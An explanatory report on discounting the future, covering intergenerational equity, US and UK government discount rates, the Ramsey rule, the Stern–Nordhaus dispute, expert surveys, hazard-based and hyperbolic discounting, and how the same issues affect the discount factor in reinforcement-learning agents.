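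This shows that compensation is possible, but the argument holds only if governments provide it. An agency that approves a polluting project because the damage is distant does not usually add to what the country leaves to future generations. Samida and Weisbach expect legislatures to deal with projects large enough to affect later generations. Legislatures do control taxes, but they may not raise them to compensate people who cannot yet vote.

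Even if the present generation invests the money, later ones could spend it. The economist Robert Lind imagined a project that returns nothing beyond the original resources but delivers them safely to people two hundred years from now, while other investments earn 10%. He thought the project could still be the better choice, because nobody knows how to make every generation in between keep reinvesting a fund. Samida and Weisbach reply that an intervening generation can undo any project. If we save petroleum for our distant descendants, our grandchildren can burn it, and if we cut carbon emissions, they can emit more.

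They concede that some transfers are probably easier to reverse than others, and this could matter a great deal. At 2%, a fund grows about sevenfold in a hundred years. If each of four successive generations spends 40% of what it inherits, the fund ends up slightly smaller than it started. A project with no return would then do better, provided that people left it alone. Whether people would leave the fund or the project alone has to be settled case by case. Lind's objection therefore doesn't defeat discounting in general, but it does mean that future people would not always get the market return.

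Samida and Weisbach find it hardest to deal with benefits that go to people in other countries. Suppose Americans pay $100 to reduce global warming, and the benefits to future people in Bangladesh have a present value of $90. Sending $90 directly would be cheaper, but there is no simple way to send money to future foreigners, and Americans may not want to. Samida and Weisbach cite an estimate, based on US foreign aid, that Americans value the lives of people in the poorest countries at as little as 1/2,000 of their own. They argue that a country unwilling to give $90 directly has no reason to spend $100 to provide $90 in benefits. One response is that a country might have a duty not to damage other people's land even if it has no duty to give them aid.

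Objections like these lead some writers to stop using present values for very long periods. In *Valuing the Future*, Marks (2011) rejects both a zero discount rate and the market rate for investments that span generations, and considers any use of present values for such investments highly problematic.

### How real interest rates have moved

The Paretian reply depends heavily on the return actually available. At 5%, investing $1 million is better than the project that yields $100 million in a century. At 2%, the investment would grow to only $7.2 million, and the project would be far better.

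Recent American government rates are closer to 2%. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, gives forecasts for Treasury notes and bonds based on federal budget assumptions. The real rates are 1.1% for three years, 1.6% for ten years, and 2.0% for twenty or thirty. The ten-year nominal rate is 3.7%, which under the Fisher relation implies inflation of about 2.1%.

Market rates have since moved well away from the forecast. By August, ten-year yields had risen to roughly 4.6%, according to the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026). This is a nominal rate, and the real rate depends on inflation over the next ten years. The real yield is about 1.1% if consumer price inflation stays at the 3.5% the committee reports for the past year, and about 2.5% if inflation falls to the 2.1% implied by the budget forecast.

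Real rates have fallen since the turn of the century, judging by the rates the US government has set for regulatory analysis. In 2003 it adopted 3%, based on the average real return on long-term government debt over the previous thirty years. In 2023 it applied almost the same method to newer figures, according to the lawyers Bergeson and Hutton, and arrived at 2%. The comparison is approximate because the methods differed slightly.

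Even on a single day, investors can earn different real rates over different periods. In Vought's figures, money earns 1.6% a year over the first ten years and 2.0% a year over twenty, which implies about 2.4% a year in the second decade. These figures do not support a constant rate, which an agent with a fixed γ would apply to both decades.

A high return is also hard to maintain for centuries. An investment that starts at one millionth of the economy and grows at 5% a year, while the economy grows at 2%, would equal the whole economy after about 480 years. Samida and Weisbach therefore limit the long-run rate to the expected growth of the economy. They also expect opportunity cost alone to justify a rate below the market rate, because market rates partly reflect impatience and other factors.

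They use this limit to answer one of Cowen and Parfit's best-known examples, in which a 21-year-old learns they must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss in Cleopatra's time would count as much as a loss about 700 million times as large today. But world output has grown by a far smaller factor since then, so no investment could have paid such a return on any large scale.

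### The two rates in US regulation

When American agencies propose a major regulation, they estimate its costs and benefits using Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. *Comments for the Record*, from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that the 2003 version has two real discount rates, 3% and 7%.

The 3% rate is meant to reflect how people trade consumption now for consumption later. The real return that savers accept on government debt roughly measures this. The 7% rate is for investment and estimates the average pre-tax return on private capital. The two rates differ partly because companies and savers pay tax on these returns, and partly because investors want a higher return for taking risks.

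The suitable rate depends on what a regulation displaces. If a rule raises the price of cars and drivers buy fewer restaurant meals as a result, they lose consumption, and 3% is the more relevant rate. If a rule leads a manufacturer to cancel a new factory, society loses what the factory would have earned, which is an argument for 7%. But using 7% over long periods also means assuming that owners keep reinvesting their earnings. With full reinvestment, $100 grows to about $2,950 in fifty years. If the owners spend the $7 of earnings each year, they benefit themselves, but people in fifty years inherit only the original $100.

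The 2023 version of the circular replaced both with a default rate of 2%. The choice makes a large difference to distant benefits:

| Real discount rate | Discount factor γ per year | $100 million in 10 years | $100 million in 50 years | $100 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 default) | 0.980 | $82.0 million | $37.2 million | $13.8 million |
| 3% (2003, consumption) | 0.971 | $74.4 million | $22.8 million | $5.2 million |
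| 7% (2003, capital) | 0.935 | $50.8 million | $3.4 million | $0.1 million |

The 2023 version began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. This restored the rates of 3% and 7%. EDGI, an advocacy group critical of the change, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts have objected under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

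Vought's memorandum of March 2026 says its Treasury rates are for decisions such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building. It says they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment, so they do not replace the rates used for those analyses. An agency could therefore use a real rate of 2% for a thirty-year lease and 7% for a safety rule. A rule that costs $10 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in fifty years passes easily at 3% but fails at 7%.

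## Growth: why an extra unit matters less to richer people

Economists also discount future money because they expect the people who receive it to be richer. An extra €100 matters much more to someone who struggles to pay the rent than to someone with a large income. If incomes keep growing, €100 will do less good in fifty years than it does today, even if there is no inflation and nobody can invest it. This is a reason to discount money and goods, but not utility. It comes closer to being about utility than the other two monetary reasons for discounting, because it depends on how much good the money does.

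### Diminishing marginal utility

Marginal utility is the extra utility that a person gets from one more unit of consumption. Economists usually assume that it diminishes, so each further unit adds less than the one before. A common way to model this is to make utility equal to the natural logarithm of consumption. Someone who consumes 20,000 a year and receives another 100 then gains

ln(20,100) − ln(20,000) = 0.0050

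Someone who consumes 40,000 gains ln(40,100) − ln(40,000) = 0.0025, which is half as much. Only the ratio of the two gains is meaningful. With logarithmic utility, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra euro, and a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody.

The logarithm belongs to a family of utility functions in which marginal utility is c^(−η), where c is consumption and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. The logarithm is the case η = 1. If η = 0, an extra euro is worth the same to a millionaire as to a beggar. If η = 0.5, as with the square-root utility of the pensioner on a fixed income, doubling consumption reduces the value of an extra euro to 71% of what it was. If η = 2, doubling consumption reduces it to a quarter.

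Economists can't measure η directly, and they use it variously to describe how evenly people like to spread their own spending over time, how much a society dislikes inequality, or how much people dislike risk. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that puts η anywhere between 0.5 and 4. At 4, an extra euro is worth only a sixteenth as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

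### The Ramsey rule

We can derive a discount rate from marginal utility by considering a small transfer of consumption from one year to the next. The average person consumes c this year and c(1 + g) next year, where g is the growth rate. We take a small amount ε from this year and provide (1 + ρ)ε next year. The discount rate is the value of ρ at which next year's gain in utility just makes up for this year's loss.

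- The loss this year is ε × c^(−η).
- The gain next year is (1 + ρ)ε × [c(1 + g)]^(−η) / (1 + δ).

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which utility itself counts for less only because it comes later. If the loss equals the gain, ε and c cancel, which leaves

1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

When the rates are small, this is very close to

ρ = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory of saving in 1928. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher, 2024) describes ρ as a hurdle rate. An investment that returns more than ρ makes the whole sequence of years better, and one that returns less makes it worse.

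Economists also write the rule with the actual return on investment on the left. Kelleher separates this version from the first because it holds only if society already saves the best possible amount. If investments return 5% and ρ is 2%, people should save more until the two rates are equal. Nothing guarantees that any real society has reached that point.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these parameters concerns climate change. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had been recommending modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. His paper *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) argued that Stern's conclusions depended decisively on discounting.

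Stern set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With consumption per person growing at 1.3% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.4%, which Drupp and colleagues report as his central rate. In his 2008 model, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of 2%, the rule gives a rate of 5.5%.

At 1.4%, a benefit of €100 in a hundred years is worth about €25 today. At 5.5% it is worth about 50 cents. Changing Stern's parameters to those of Nordhaus, separately and together, shows where the difference comes from:

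| Parameters | δ | η | g | Discount rate | €100 in 100 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | €24.90 |
| Stern, with growth of 2% | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | €12.50 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | €7.00 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | €6.30 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η and growth of 2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | €1.80 |
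| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | €0.47 |

The growth term accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. Pure time preference, δ, accounts for the other 1.4, although Nordhaus's critique concentrated on Stern's near-zero value for it. Over a century, the difference in δ alone reduces the value of the benefit to about a quarter, while the difference in the growth term alone reduces it to about a fourteenth.

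How much of the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates comes from pure time preference depends on the growth forecast. *close to zero* (2006), a commentary on the economics blog Crooked Timber, uses 2% as a reasonable estimate of growth, which puts Stern's rate at 2.1%. Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%, which his δ and η would produce if growth were 1.5%. At that rate, €100 in a century is worth €1.20 today, and pure time preference accounts for nearly half of the remaining difference from Stern.

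Nordhaus moved δ and η together so that his model's return on capital would match the return investors actually earn. If that return is 5.5% and growth is 2%, the Ramsey rule requires δ to be 3.5% when η is 1, 1.5% when η is 2, and −0.5% when η is 3. Stern's combination of a low η and a low δ cannot match such a return.

That objection works if the purpose of the model is to describe what people do. Stern chose his parameters for ethical reasons, and a society may well save less than it should. Kelleher makes a similar reply to economists who infer δ and η from the behaviour of governments. He argues that they find out, at best, what value judgments nations have made, which leaves open what judgments they ought to make.

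Growth is a much weaker reason to discount benefits that grow with the economy. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate system that would destroy 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards, and calculated that on Stern's assumptions it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption now to remove it. He thought this absurd. The result is so large partly because, with logarithmic utility, losing 0.01% of consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. The loss in euros grows at rate g and the growth term discounts it at rate g, which leaves only δ. With a constant population, a simple version of the calculation gives about 8% of a year's consumption. A larger future population raises this figure because the same percentage loss affects more people.

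### Counting growth twice

The derivation used growth to convert consumption into utility. Once someone has made that conversion, growth has no further work to do.

Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year, so that it doubles in 35 years. A person who consumes 20,000 today gets 0.0050 units of utility from an extra 100. In 35 years they will consume 40,000, and an extra 100 will provide 0.0025. An economist can take account of the difference in either of two ways:

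- Working in money, they discount the later 100 by 2% a year for 35 years, which makes it equivalent to 50 today. An extra 50 today provides 0.0025 units of utility.
- Working in utility, they write down 0.0025 directly and apply no discount for growth.

If they discount the 0.0025 by 2% a year, they get 0.00125. This halves the value of the money a second time, even though income has doubled only once. The result would be right for someone who consumes 80,000, but nobody in the example consumes that much.

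Kelleher makes the same point by giving well-being its own hurdle rate. A policy that lowers well-being by one unit this year is worthwhile if it adds at least 1 + δ units next year, and this condition does not include g. With Stern's values, the hurdle rate is 1.4% for consumption and 0.1% for well-being.

The two rates are easy to confuse because "social discount rate" can mean either one. Nordhaus uses it for the rate on welfare, while Drupp and colleagues use it for the rate on consumption. When Nordhaus writes that Stern's social discount rate is essentially zero, he means the 0.1% rate on welfare. At that rate a benefit a century away keeps 90% of its weight, whereas at the 1.4% rate on consumption it keeps 25%.

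Prioritarians think that extra utility counts for less when it goes to someone who is already well off, even after allowing for diminishing marginal utility. If later people will be better off, a prioritarian will give less weight to their utility. But that weight depends on how well their lives are going, so equally fortunate people alive today would get the same weight.

The designer of an artificial agent can make the same mistake as the economist. Suppose a program manages €700,000 for a retired client over 35 years, the savings earn 2% a year after inflation, and the program's reward each year is the logarithm of what the client spends. With γ = 1, the best plan starts at €20,000 and increases spending by 2% a year, to about €39,200 in the last year. A euro held back for a year becomes €1.02, but the client is then spending 2% more, so each extra euro adds only 1/1.02 as much reward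 and the two effects cancel exactly.

Now suppose the designer notices that the client will be nearly twice as rich by the end and sets γ = 1/1.02 to allow for it. The best plan is then to spend about €27,450 every year. The client no longer grows richer, so the discount has removed the growth that was supposed to justify it. The logarithm already accounted for growth. If the reward were the number of euros spent, the designer would have a better case for some adjustment, although it would be more accurate to measure how much the euros help the client.

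### When growth is negative, uneven or uncertain

The growth term is a reason to discount consumption only insofar as the growth forecast is reliable. If people become poorer, the term becomes negative. With Stern's δ and η and consumption falling by 1% a year, the discount rate is −0.9%, so €100 in a hundred years counts for as much as €247 today. Diminishing marginal utility implies this, because the later recipients will consume little more than a third as much as we do and will need the money more.

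Growth also varies from year to year, so the discount rate must too. Kelleher's version of the formula uses a separate rate for each year and weights a distant benefit by the product of the yearly discount factors. As with uneven inflation, a constant average rate can give the right weight at the end of a period but the wrong weights before then. Diminishing marginal utility therefore produces an exponential curve only if both g and η stay constant.

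Nobody knows what growth will be over a century, and this uncertainty lowers the discount rate. If people consume 20,000 euros today and are equally likely to consume 20,000 or 80,000 in fifty years, an extra euro will then be worth either as much as today or a quarter as much, which averages 0.625. Averaging the two forecasts to 50,000 first, and then valuing a euro at that level, gives only 0.4. The poorer future should count for more because an extra euro does the most good there.

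If growth varies randomly and independently from year to year, Drupp and colleagues show that the Ramsey rule becomes

ρ = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where g is now expected growth and σ² is the variance of growth. For η = 2 and σ = 3.6%, a value common in this literature, the last term lowers the rate by about 0.4 percentage points. The reduction can be much larger if there is some chance of a severe and lasting depression.

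Average consumption also hides inequality. Standard climate models use consumption per person and assume that everyone alive at the same time consumes the same amount. Kelleher adopts this assumption for simplicity but calls it "obviously false". Suppose that average consumption doubles from 20,000 to 40,000, but half of the later population has 10,000 and the other half 70,000. With logarithmic utility, the Ramsey rule halves the value of a later euro. For the poorer half, though, an extra euro is worth twice as much as it is to someone with 20,000 today. If a project spreads its benefits equally over the whole later population, each euro is worth 1.14 times as much on average as a euro today, so the correct discount rate is negative even though average consumption has doubled.

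A high η also favours redistribution among people alive today. If η is 2, an extra euro is worth a hundred times as much to a person who consumes €5,000 as to one who consumes €50,000. The reasoning that discounts benefits to our rich descendants would then justify taking €100 from the richer person even if only €2 reached the poorer one. Few governments act as if they believed this. A government might reply that it has special duties to its own citizens, or that people have a right to what they earn. These may be good replies, but the Ramsey rule leaves out such considerations, and they might also affect what we owe to later generations.

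Cowen and Parfit concluded that if we give later people's gains less weight because those people will be richer, we should discount for wealth directly and not for time. A rule based on time gives the wrong answer when later people are not richer, as with the poor of the next century. An economist could reply that the Ramsey rule already discounts for wealth, because g is a forecast of how rich people will be, and the date only determines which forecast to use. This is a fair defence of Kelleher's version, which has a separate rate for each year, provided that the analyst also considers who receives the benefit. It does not defend a constant rate, which shrinks benefits by the same percentage each year whatever happens to people's incomes.

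### Goods that money cannot replace

The Ramsey rule treats consumption as a single good that people have more of each year. But as people grow richer, they may have many more phones and the same amount of countryside, or less. An extra phone then loses value, but an extra walk in the countryside may not.

Walks in the valley threatened by the airport could therefore become more valuable relative to other goods. Economists such as Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner, in work published in 2007, have tried to explain how fast such a value should rise. In the standard model, utility depends on ordinary goods, which grow at rate g, and environmental goods, which grow at rate h. A number s, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind can replace the other. The relative value of the environmental goods then rises each year by about

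(g − h) / s

If ordinary goods grow by 2% a year and the countryside stays the same size, everything depends on s. The following figures again value a year of walks at €100 today and use a discount rate of 2% for ordinary goods:

| Elasticity of substitution s | Rise in the value of walks per year | Value of walks in year 50 | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1% | €164 | €61 |
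| 1 | 2% | €269 | €100 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 4% | €725 | €269 |

When phones and cinemas are good substitutes for walks, later walks should still be discounted, but by less than usual. When they are poor substitutes, later walks should count for more than present ones, and the €37 that an analyst gets by ignoring the rise in value is less than a seventh of the correct figure. If the countryside is also shrinking, h is negative and the value rises even faster.

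These results explain the future prices that Samida and Weisbach said analysts should use, but those prices are still hard to forecast. Economists can estimate s from what people pay today, but few people have had to choose between goods and nature when goods were abundant and nature was almost gone. Substitution might also become harder as nature becomes scarcer. A park might easily replace the first hectare of forest that is lost, but perhaps nothing could replace the last.

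### What economists and philosophers recommend

Stern and Nordhaus became famous partly because their rates were so far apart. To find out how typical those rates were, Drupp and colleagues identified 627 people who had published on social discounting in 103 leading economics journals since 2000. In 2014 they asked them to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects last more than a hundred years. They received 197 usable replies, 185 of them with numbers.

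| Economists' answers | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate on consumption | 2% | 2.27% | 0% | 10% |
| Pure time preference δ | 0.5% | 1.10% | 0% | 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Growth g | 1.6% | 1.70% | −2% | 5% |

The experts agreed more than the extremes suggest. Just over two thirds recommended a rate between 1% and 3%, and 77% found 2% acceptable, while 58% accepted Stern's 1.4% and 31% accepted Nordhaus's 4.5%. They agreed much less on pure time preference, for which the most common answer was zero but the mean was 1.1%.

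Only 36 experts recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule implies from their own δ, η and g. When Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each expert's answers, the median result was 3%, a full point above the median recommendation. The close fit between the medians and the rule (0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1) is therefore misleading. Under the rule, raising the growth term by one point should raise the recommended rate by one point, but among these experts a growth term one point higher went with a recommended rate only 0.15 points higher.

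The experts' comments help explain why. Many mentioned uncertainty about growth, and they recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the others did. Those who mentioned the scarcity of environmental goods recommended rates almost one percentage point lower. Some experts recommended higher rates than the simple Ramsey rule implied, usually because they thought public projects should earn what the money could earn elsewhere. For the 97 experts who recommended lower rates than the rule implied, ordinary uncertainty about growth can't explain most of the gap. To explain it, growth would have to vary about three times as much as economists usually assume.

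The survey has weaknesses. Its search method favoured economists at institutions in rich countries, and it included co-authors who may have known little about discounting. Drupp and colleagues found no systematic difference between the answers and those of 38 people who replied late. Still, a majority of the 627 never answered, and the median opinion may rest on poor reasons. Many of the questions were ethical, and economists have no special training in ethics.

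For that reason, some of the same researchers put the questions to philosophers. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, identified 46 philosophers with publications on discounting. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave numbers and 11 recommended a discount rate. Their median rate was 2.4% and their mean was 2.27%, the same as the economists' mean. Their median δ, 0.075%, was much lower than the economists', and their median η, 1.25, was slightly higher.

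A low δ reduces the discount rate, while a high η increases it if people are growing richer. Nesje and colleagues put the median values from each discipline into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The model's estimate of the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. In both cases, the best policy kept warming to about 1.4°C at the end of the century.

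This agreement is fragile, because eleven answers are too few to show that two groups hold the same view, and no philosopher held the median combination of δ and η. Three of them chose δ = 0 and η = 2. Those values cut the estimated damage from a tonne by about half, to $112, even though these philosophers give later utility the same weight as present utility. They discount more because they expect later people to be richer and give that more weight.

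Several philosophers objected to reducing the question to these parameters at all. One would set η at 1.5 for most purposes but at zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as harm from climate change. On that view, later people's wealth can be a reason to give them fewer benefits but does nothing to excuse harming them.

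## Risk, consistent plans and the exponential shape

A reward that may never arrive is worth less than a certain one, whether it is money, a meal or the enjoyment of the meal. Risk is therefore a reason to discount enjoyment itself, whereas inflation, interest and growth are reasons to discount only money or goods. If the risk of losing the reward is the same in every period, discounting for it gives an exactly exponential curve.

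### A constant risk of losing everything

The hazard rate is the chance per period of losing for good a reward that is still to come. Suppose that an agent collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and that after each period there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends. The agent simply wants the largest total and does no discounting. It is sure to get r₁. It gets r₂ only if it survives once, which has probability γ, and r₃ only if it survives twice, which has probability γ². Its expected total is therefore

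r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This is the discounted sum from the beginning of the report. Dewanto and Gallagher, who credit the result to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman, note that it holds for every plan the agent might follow. So an agent that faces this risk and doesn't discount will choose the same plan as one that faces no risk and discounts by γ. With γ = 0.99, the first agent lasts 100 periods on average, which equals the second agent's effective horizon.

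Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, illustrate the idea with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may come first and eat them all. If the chance of this is 5% each hour, berries that will ripen in ten hours are worth about 60% as much to the blackbird as ripe ones (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599). This discount comes entirely from the risk of crows, so it doesn't require the bird to prefer the present.

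When the reward is money, the argument must also assume that the recipient is risk-neutral, and so values a 60% chance of €100 at €60. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) derives the exponential under this assumption, but most people would pay less than the expected value for a large gamble. The assumption is easier to accept for utility, because economists usually define utility so that people prefer whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. The dinner in ten years is then worth its enjoyment multiplied by the chance that it takes place.

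An artificial agent's reward works in the same way. If a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step, its designers can set γ = 0.99 and leave the breakdowns out of their simulation. Or they can simulate the breakdowns and set γ = 1. If they simulate the breakdowns and also set γ = 0.99, they count the risk twice, and the robot's effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

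### Where the argument from risk stops

Cowen and Parfit accepted that we should give less weight to less likely outcomes, but they objected to using time as a stand-in for probability. A forecast for next year is usually more reliable than one for the next century, but the chance of error doesn't grow at a fixed percentage per year, and many predictions become more likely to be true the further ahead they reach.

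Suppose a cask of nuclear waste has a 1% chance of starting to leak each year. The chance that it is leaking is about 10% after ten years and over 99% after 500. Someone who discounted the harm at 1% a year to allow for uncertainty would give the harm from a leaking cask in year 500 less than 1% of its full weight, although the cask is almost certain to be leaking by then. This constant hazard makes the harm more likely with time, unlike the blackbird's, which makes the benefit less likely.

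It also matters whose reward is at risk. The chance that a 65-year-old will die is a reason for them to discount their own later pleasures, but not for a government to discount the pleasures of people in fifty years, because other people will be alive to enjoy them. To justify discounting for risk, the government would need a hazard that threatens everyone. Stern's 0.1% a year allows for the possibility that humanity dies out, and implies a 90% chance of surviving the next century. Although it takes the place of δ in the Ramsey rule, it is a hazard rate and doesn't express a preference for earlier utility.

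Another difficulty is that hazards often depend on what the agent does. Consider a machine that earns 1 per hour at normal speed, with a 1% chance each hour of breaking down for good. At high speed it earns 1.5 per hour, but the chance of a breakdown is 2%. Its expected total earnings are 1/0.01 = 100 at normal speed and 1.5/0.02 = 75 at high speed, so it should run at normal speed. If its controller discounts both streams by γ = 0.99, it values them at 100 and 150 and chooses high speed. A fixed γ implies the same danger whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to be careful. Dewanto and Gallagher acknowledge that γ may represent termination inaccurately when termination depends on the agent's situation or actions.

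The hazards people face also seem too small to explain how steeply they discount. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a preprint comparing discounting in biology, economics and machine learning, cites earlier studies in which mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals. Even Americans in their mid-sixties have only about a 1% to 1.6% chance of dying in a given year, according to the figures it uses. Most of the US service personnel who chose a lump sum over yearly payments were much younger, and they gave up a real return of 12.8%.

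Other risks, such as a debtor not paying or food spoiling, could explain some of this difference. Tannira and Bettencourt also point to causes besides risk of loss, such as the opportunity cost of waiting and the urgent needs of people close to subsistence. Experiments with money largely measure the return people require on it, so mortality was unlikely to account for the results. But anyone who uses the risk of death to defend a 5% discount rate on utility has to explain where most of the 5% comes from.

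### When the hazard is unknown

The exponential curve requires the agent to know the hazard rate as well as the rate to be constant. Suppose that a reward faces a hazard of either 1% or 10% a year for as long as it is outstanding, and that the two are equally likely. The chance that it survives t years is the average of the two possibilities:

½ × 0.99ᵗ + ½ × 0.90ᵗ

The chance of loss in the first year is 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%. A reward that faces the higher hazard will probably disappear within a few decades, so one that survives fifty years almost certainly faces the lower hazard.

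| Years survived | Chance that the hazard is 10% | Chance of loss in the next year | Chance of surviving this long | The same, with a known hazard of 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% | 47% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 18% | 0.3% |

An agent that discounts at a constant 5.5% therefore gives a reward a hundred years away about a fiftieth of the weight it should have. No other constant rate gives the right weight at every horizon either. A rate of 1.7%, for example, is right at a hundred years but gives far too much weight at twenty.

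This result depends on the hazard staying the same once it is set. If it changed at random every year, with 1% and 10% equally likely each time, the agent could learn nothing about the next year from having survived so far. The chance of surviving t years would then be 0.945ᵗ, which is exponential. So uncertainty about the hazard makes the curve non-exponential only when the agent could learn something from having survived.

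Sozou considered a wider range of possible hazards. As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, he assumed that the hazard rate λ could be any positive number, with high values less likely than low ones according to an exponential distribution. If the mean of this distribution is k, the average chance of surviving for time t is

∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is the hyperbolic rule, which psychologists often fit to people's choices. Each possible hazard produces an exponential curve, and the average of the curves is a hyperbola. Its effective rate after time t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 5.5%, the rate falls to about 1.5% after fifty years and 0.2% after five hundred. It keeps falling towards zero, since Sozou's distribution includes hazards as close to zero as one likes.

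The hyperbola also lacks one of the main practical advantages of discounting, a finite total for an endless stream of rewards. Its weights, 1/(1 + kt), shrink so slowly that an endless stream of equal rewards has an infinite total. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a broader family in which the agent's belief about the hazard follows a gamma distribution with shape α. This gives weights of 1/(1 + t/β)^α, where β is the distribution's second parameter. They prove that, for bounded rewards, the total is always finite when α is greater than 1. Sozou's hyperbola has α = 1, so it does not meet this condition.

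### Uncertain interest rates and the Green Book

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman made a parallel argument about interest. Suppose capital will earn either 1% or 7% a year for the next century, and nobody knows which. A payment of €1 million in a hundred years is worth €370,000 today if the return is 1% and about €1,200 if it is 7%. The average is €185,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Over longer periods the single rate falls towards 1%, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average.

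Christian Gollier replied in 2004 that one could just as well average future values. A euro invested today will become either €2.70 or €868, an average of €435. An investment of €2,300 would therefore grow to €1 million on average, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. This rate rises towards 7% as the horizon lengthens. Under the same uncertainty, the two methods give present values that differ by a factor of about eighty, and economists came to call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

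The two methods give most weight to different futures. Most of Gollier's €435 comes from the future in which capital earns 7%, where people will probably be very rich. Suppose that utility is logarithmic and that consumption grows in proportion to the return on savings. An extra euro is then worth 1/868 as much in the rich future as today, and 1/2.70 as much in the poorer one. A euro invested today adds the same utility in both futures, because the number of euros grows by the same factor as the value of each falls. A guaranteed euro in a hundred years adds, on average, 0.185 times as much utility as a euro today, which is Weitzman's answer.

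Gollier and Weitzman showed in 2010 that the two methods agree once both allow for the value of money in each future. The rate then declines towards its lowest possible level if uncertainty about returns is lasting. This supports a declining rate on consumption but gives no reason to discount utility, since the argument starts by converting euros into utility.

The British government has used declining discount rates since the 2003 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending. In the 2022 edition, the standard rate is 3.5% for the first thirty years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The 2003 schedule continued down to 1% for years after 300, and the Treasury attributed the decline mainly to uncertainty about the future. The initial 3.5% includes one percentage point for the risk of a catastrophe that would eliminate or radically change a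 project's returns.

With the 2003 schedule, a benefit of £100 million in a hundred years is worth £5.1 million today, compared with £3.2 million at a constant 3.5%. At two hundred years, the schedule gives about six times the value that the constant rate does. But it counts years from the date of the appraisal, so it starts again at 3.5% whenever a later government repeats the appraisal. The two governments can then disagree even if nothing else has changed.

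### Why a plan can fall apart

Suppose that an agent gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay), which is the hyperbolic rule with k = 1. It can have 100 at step 30 or 110 at step 31. At step 0, it values them as follows:

- 100 at step 30 is worth 100/31 = 3.23.
- 110 at step 31 is worth 110/32 = 3.44.

The agent plans to wait for the 110. At step 30, however, the 100 is available immediately and keeps its full value, while the 110 is one step away and is worth only 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the 100. It has learned nothing new, and the rewards and their dates have not changed. The agent changes its mind soon after step 21, when the two options are worth 10 each.

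An agent that discounts exponentially can't do this. It prefers the 110 if 110γ is greater than 100, which means γ is above about 0.91, and the comparison is the same at step 0 and at step 30. Economists call this time consistency, which means keeping to an earlier plan when its date arrives, unless there is new information.

In 1955, Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only consistent rule among those in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay. As time passes, the delays to two rewards one step apart shrink by the same amount. For the agent to keep trading them off at the same rate, the weight must fall by the same proportion between delays of 30 and 31 steps as between 0 and 1. Applying this to every delay gives weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on.

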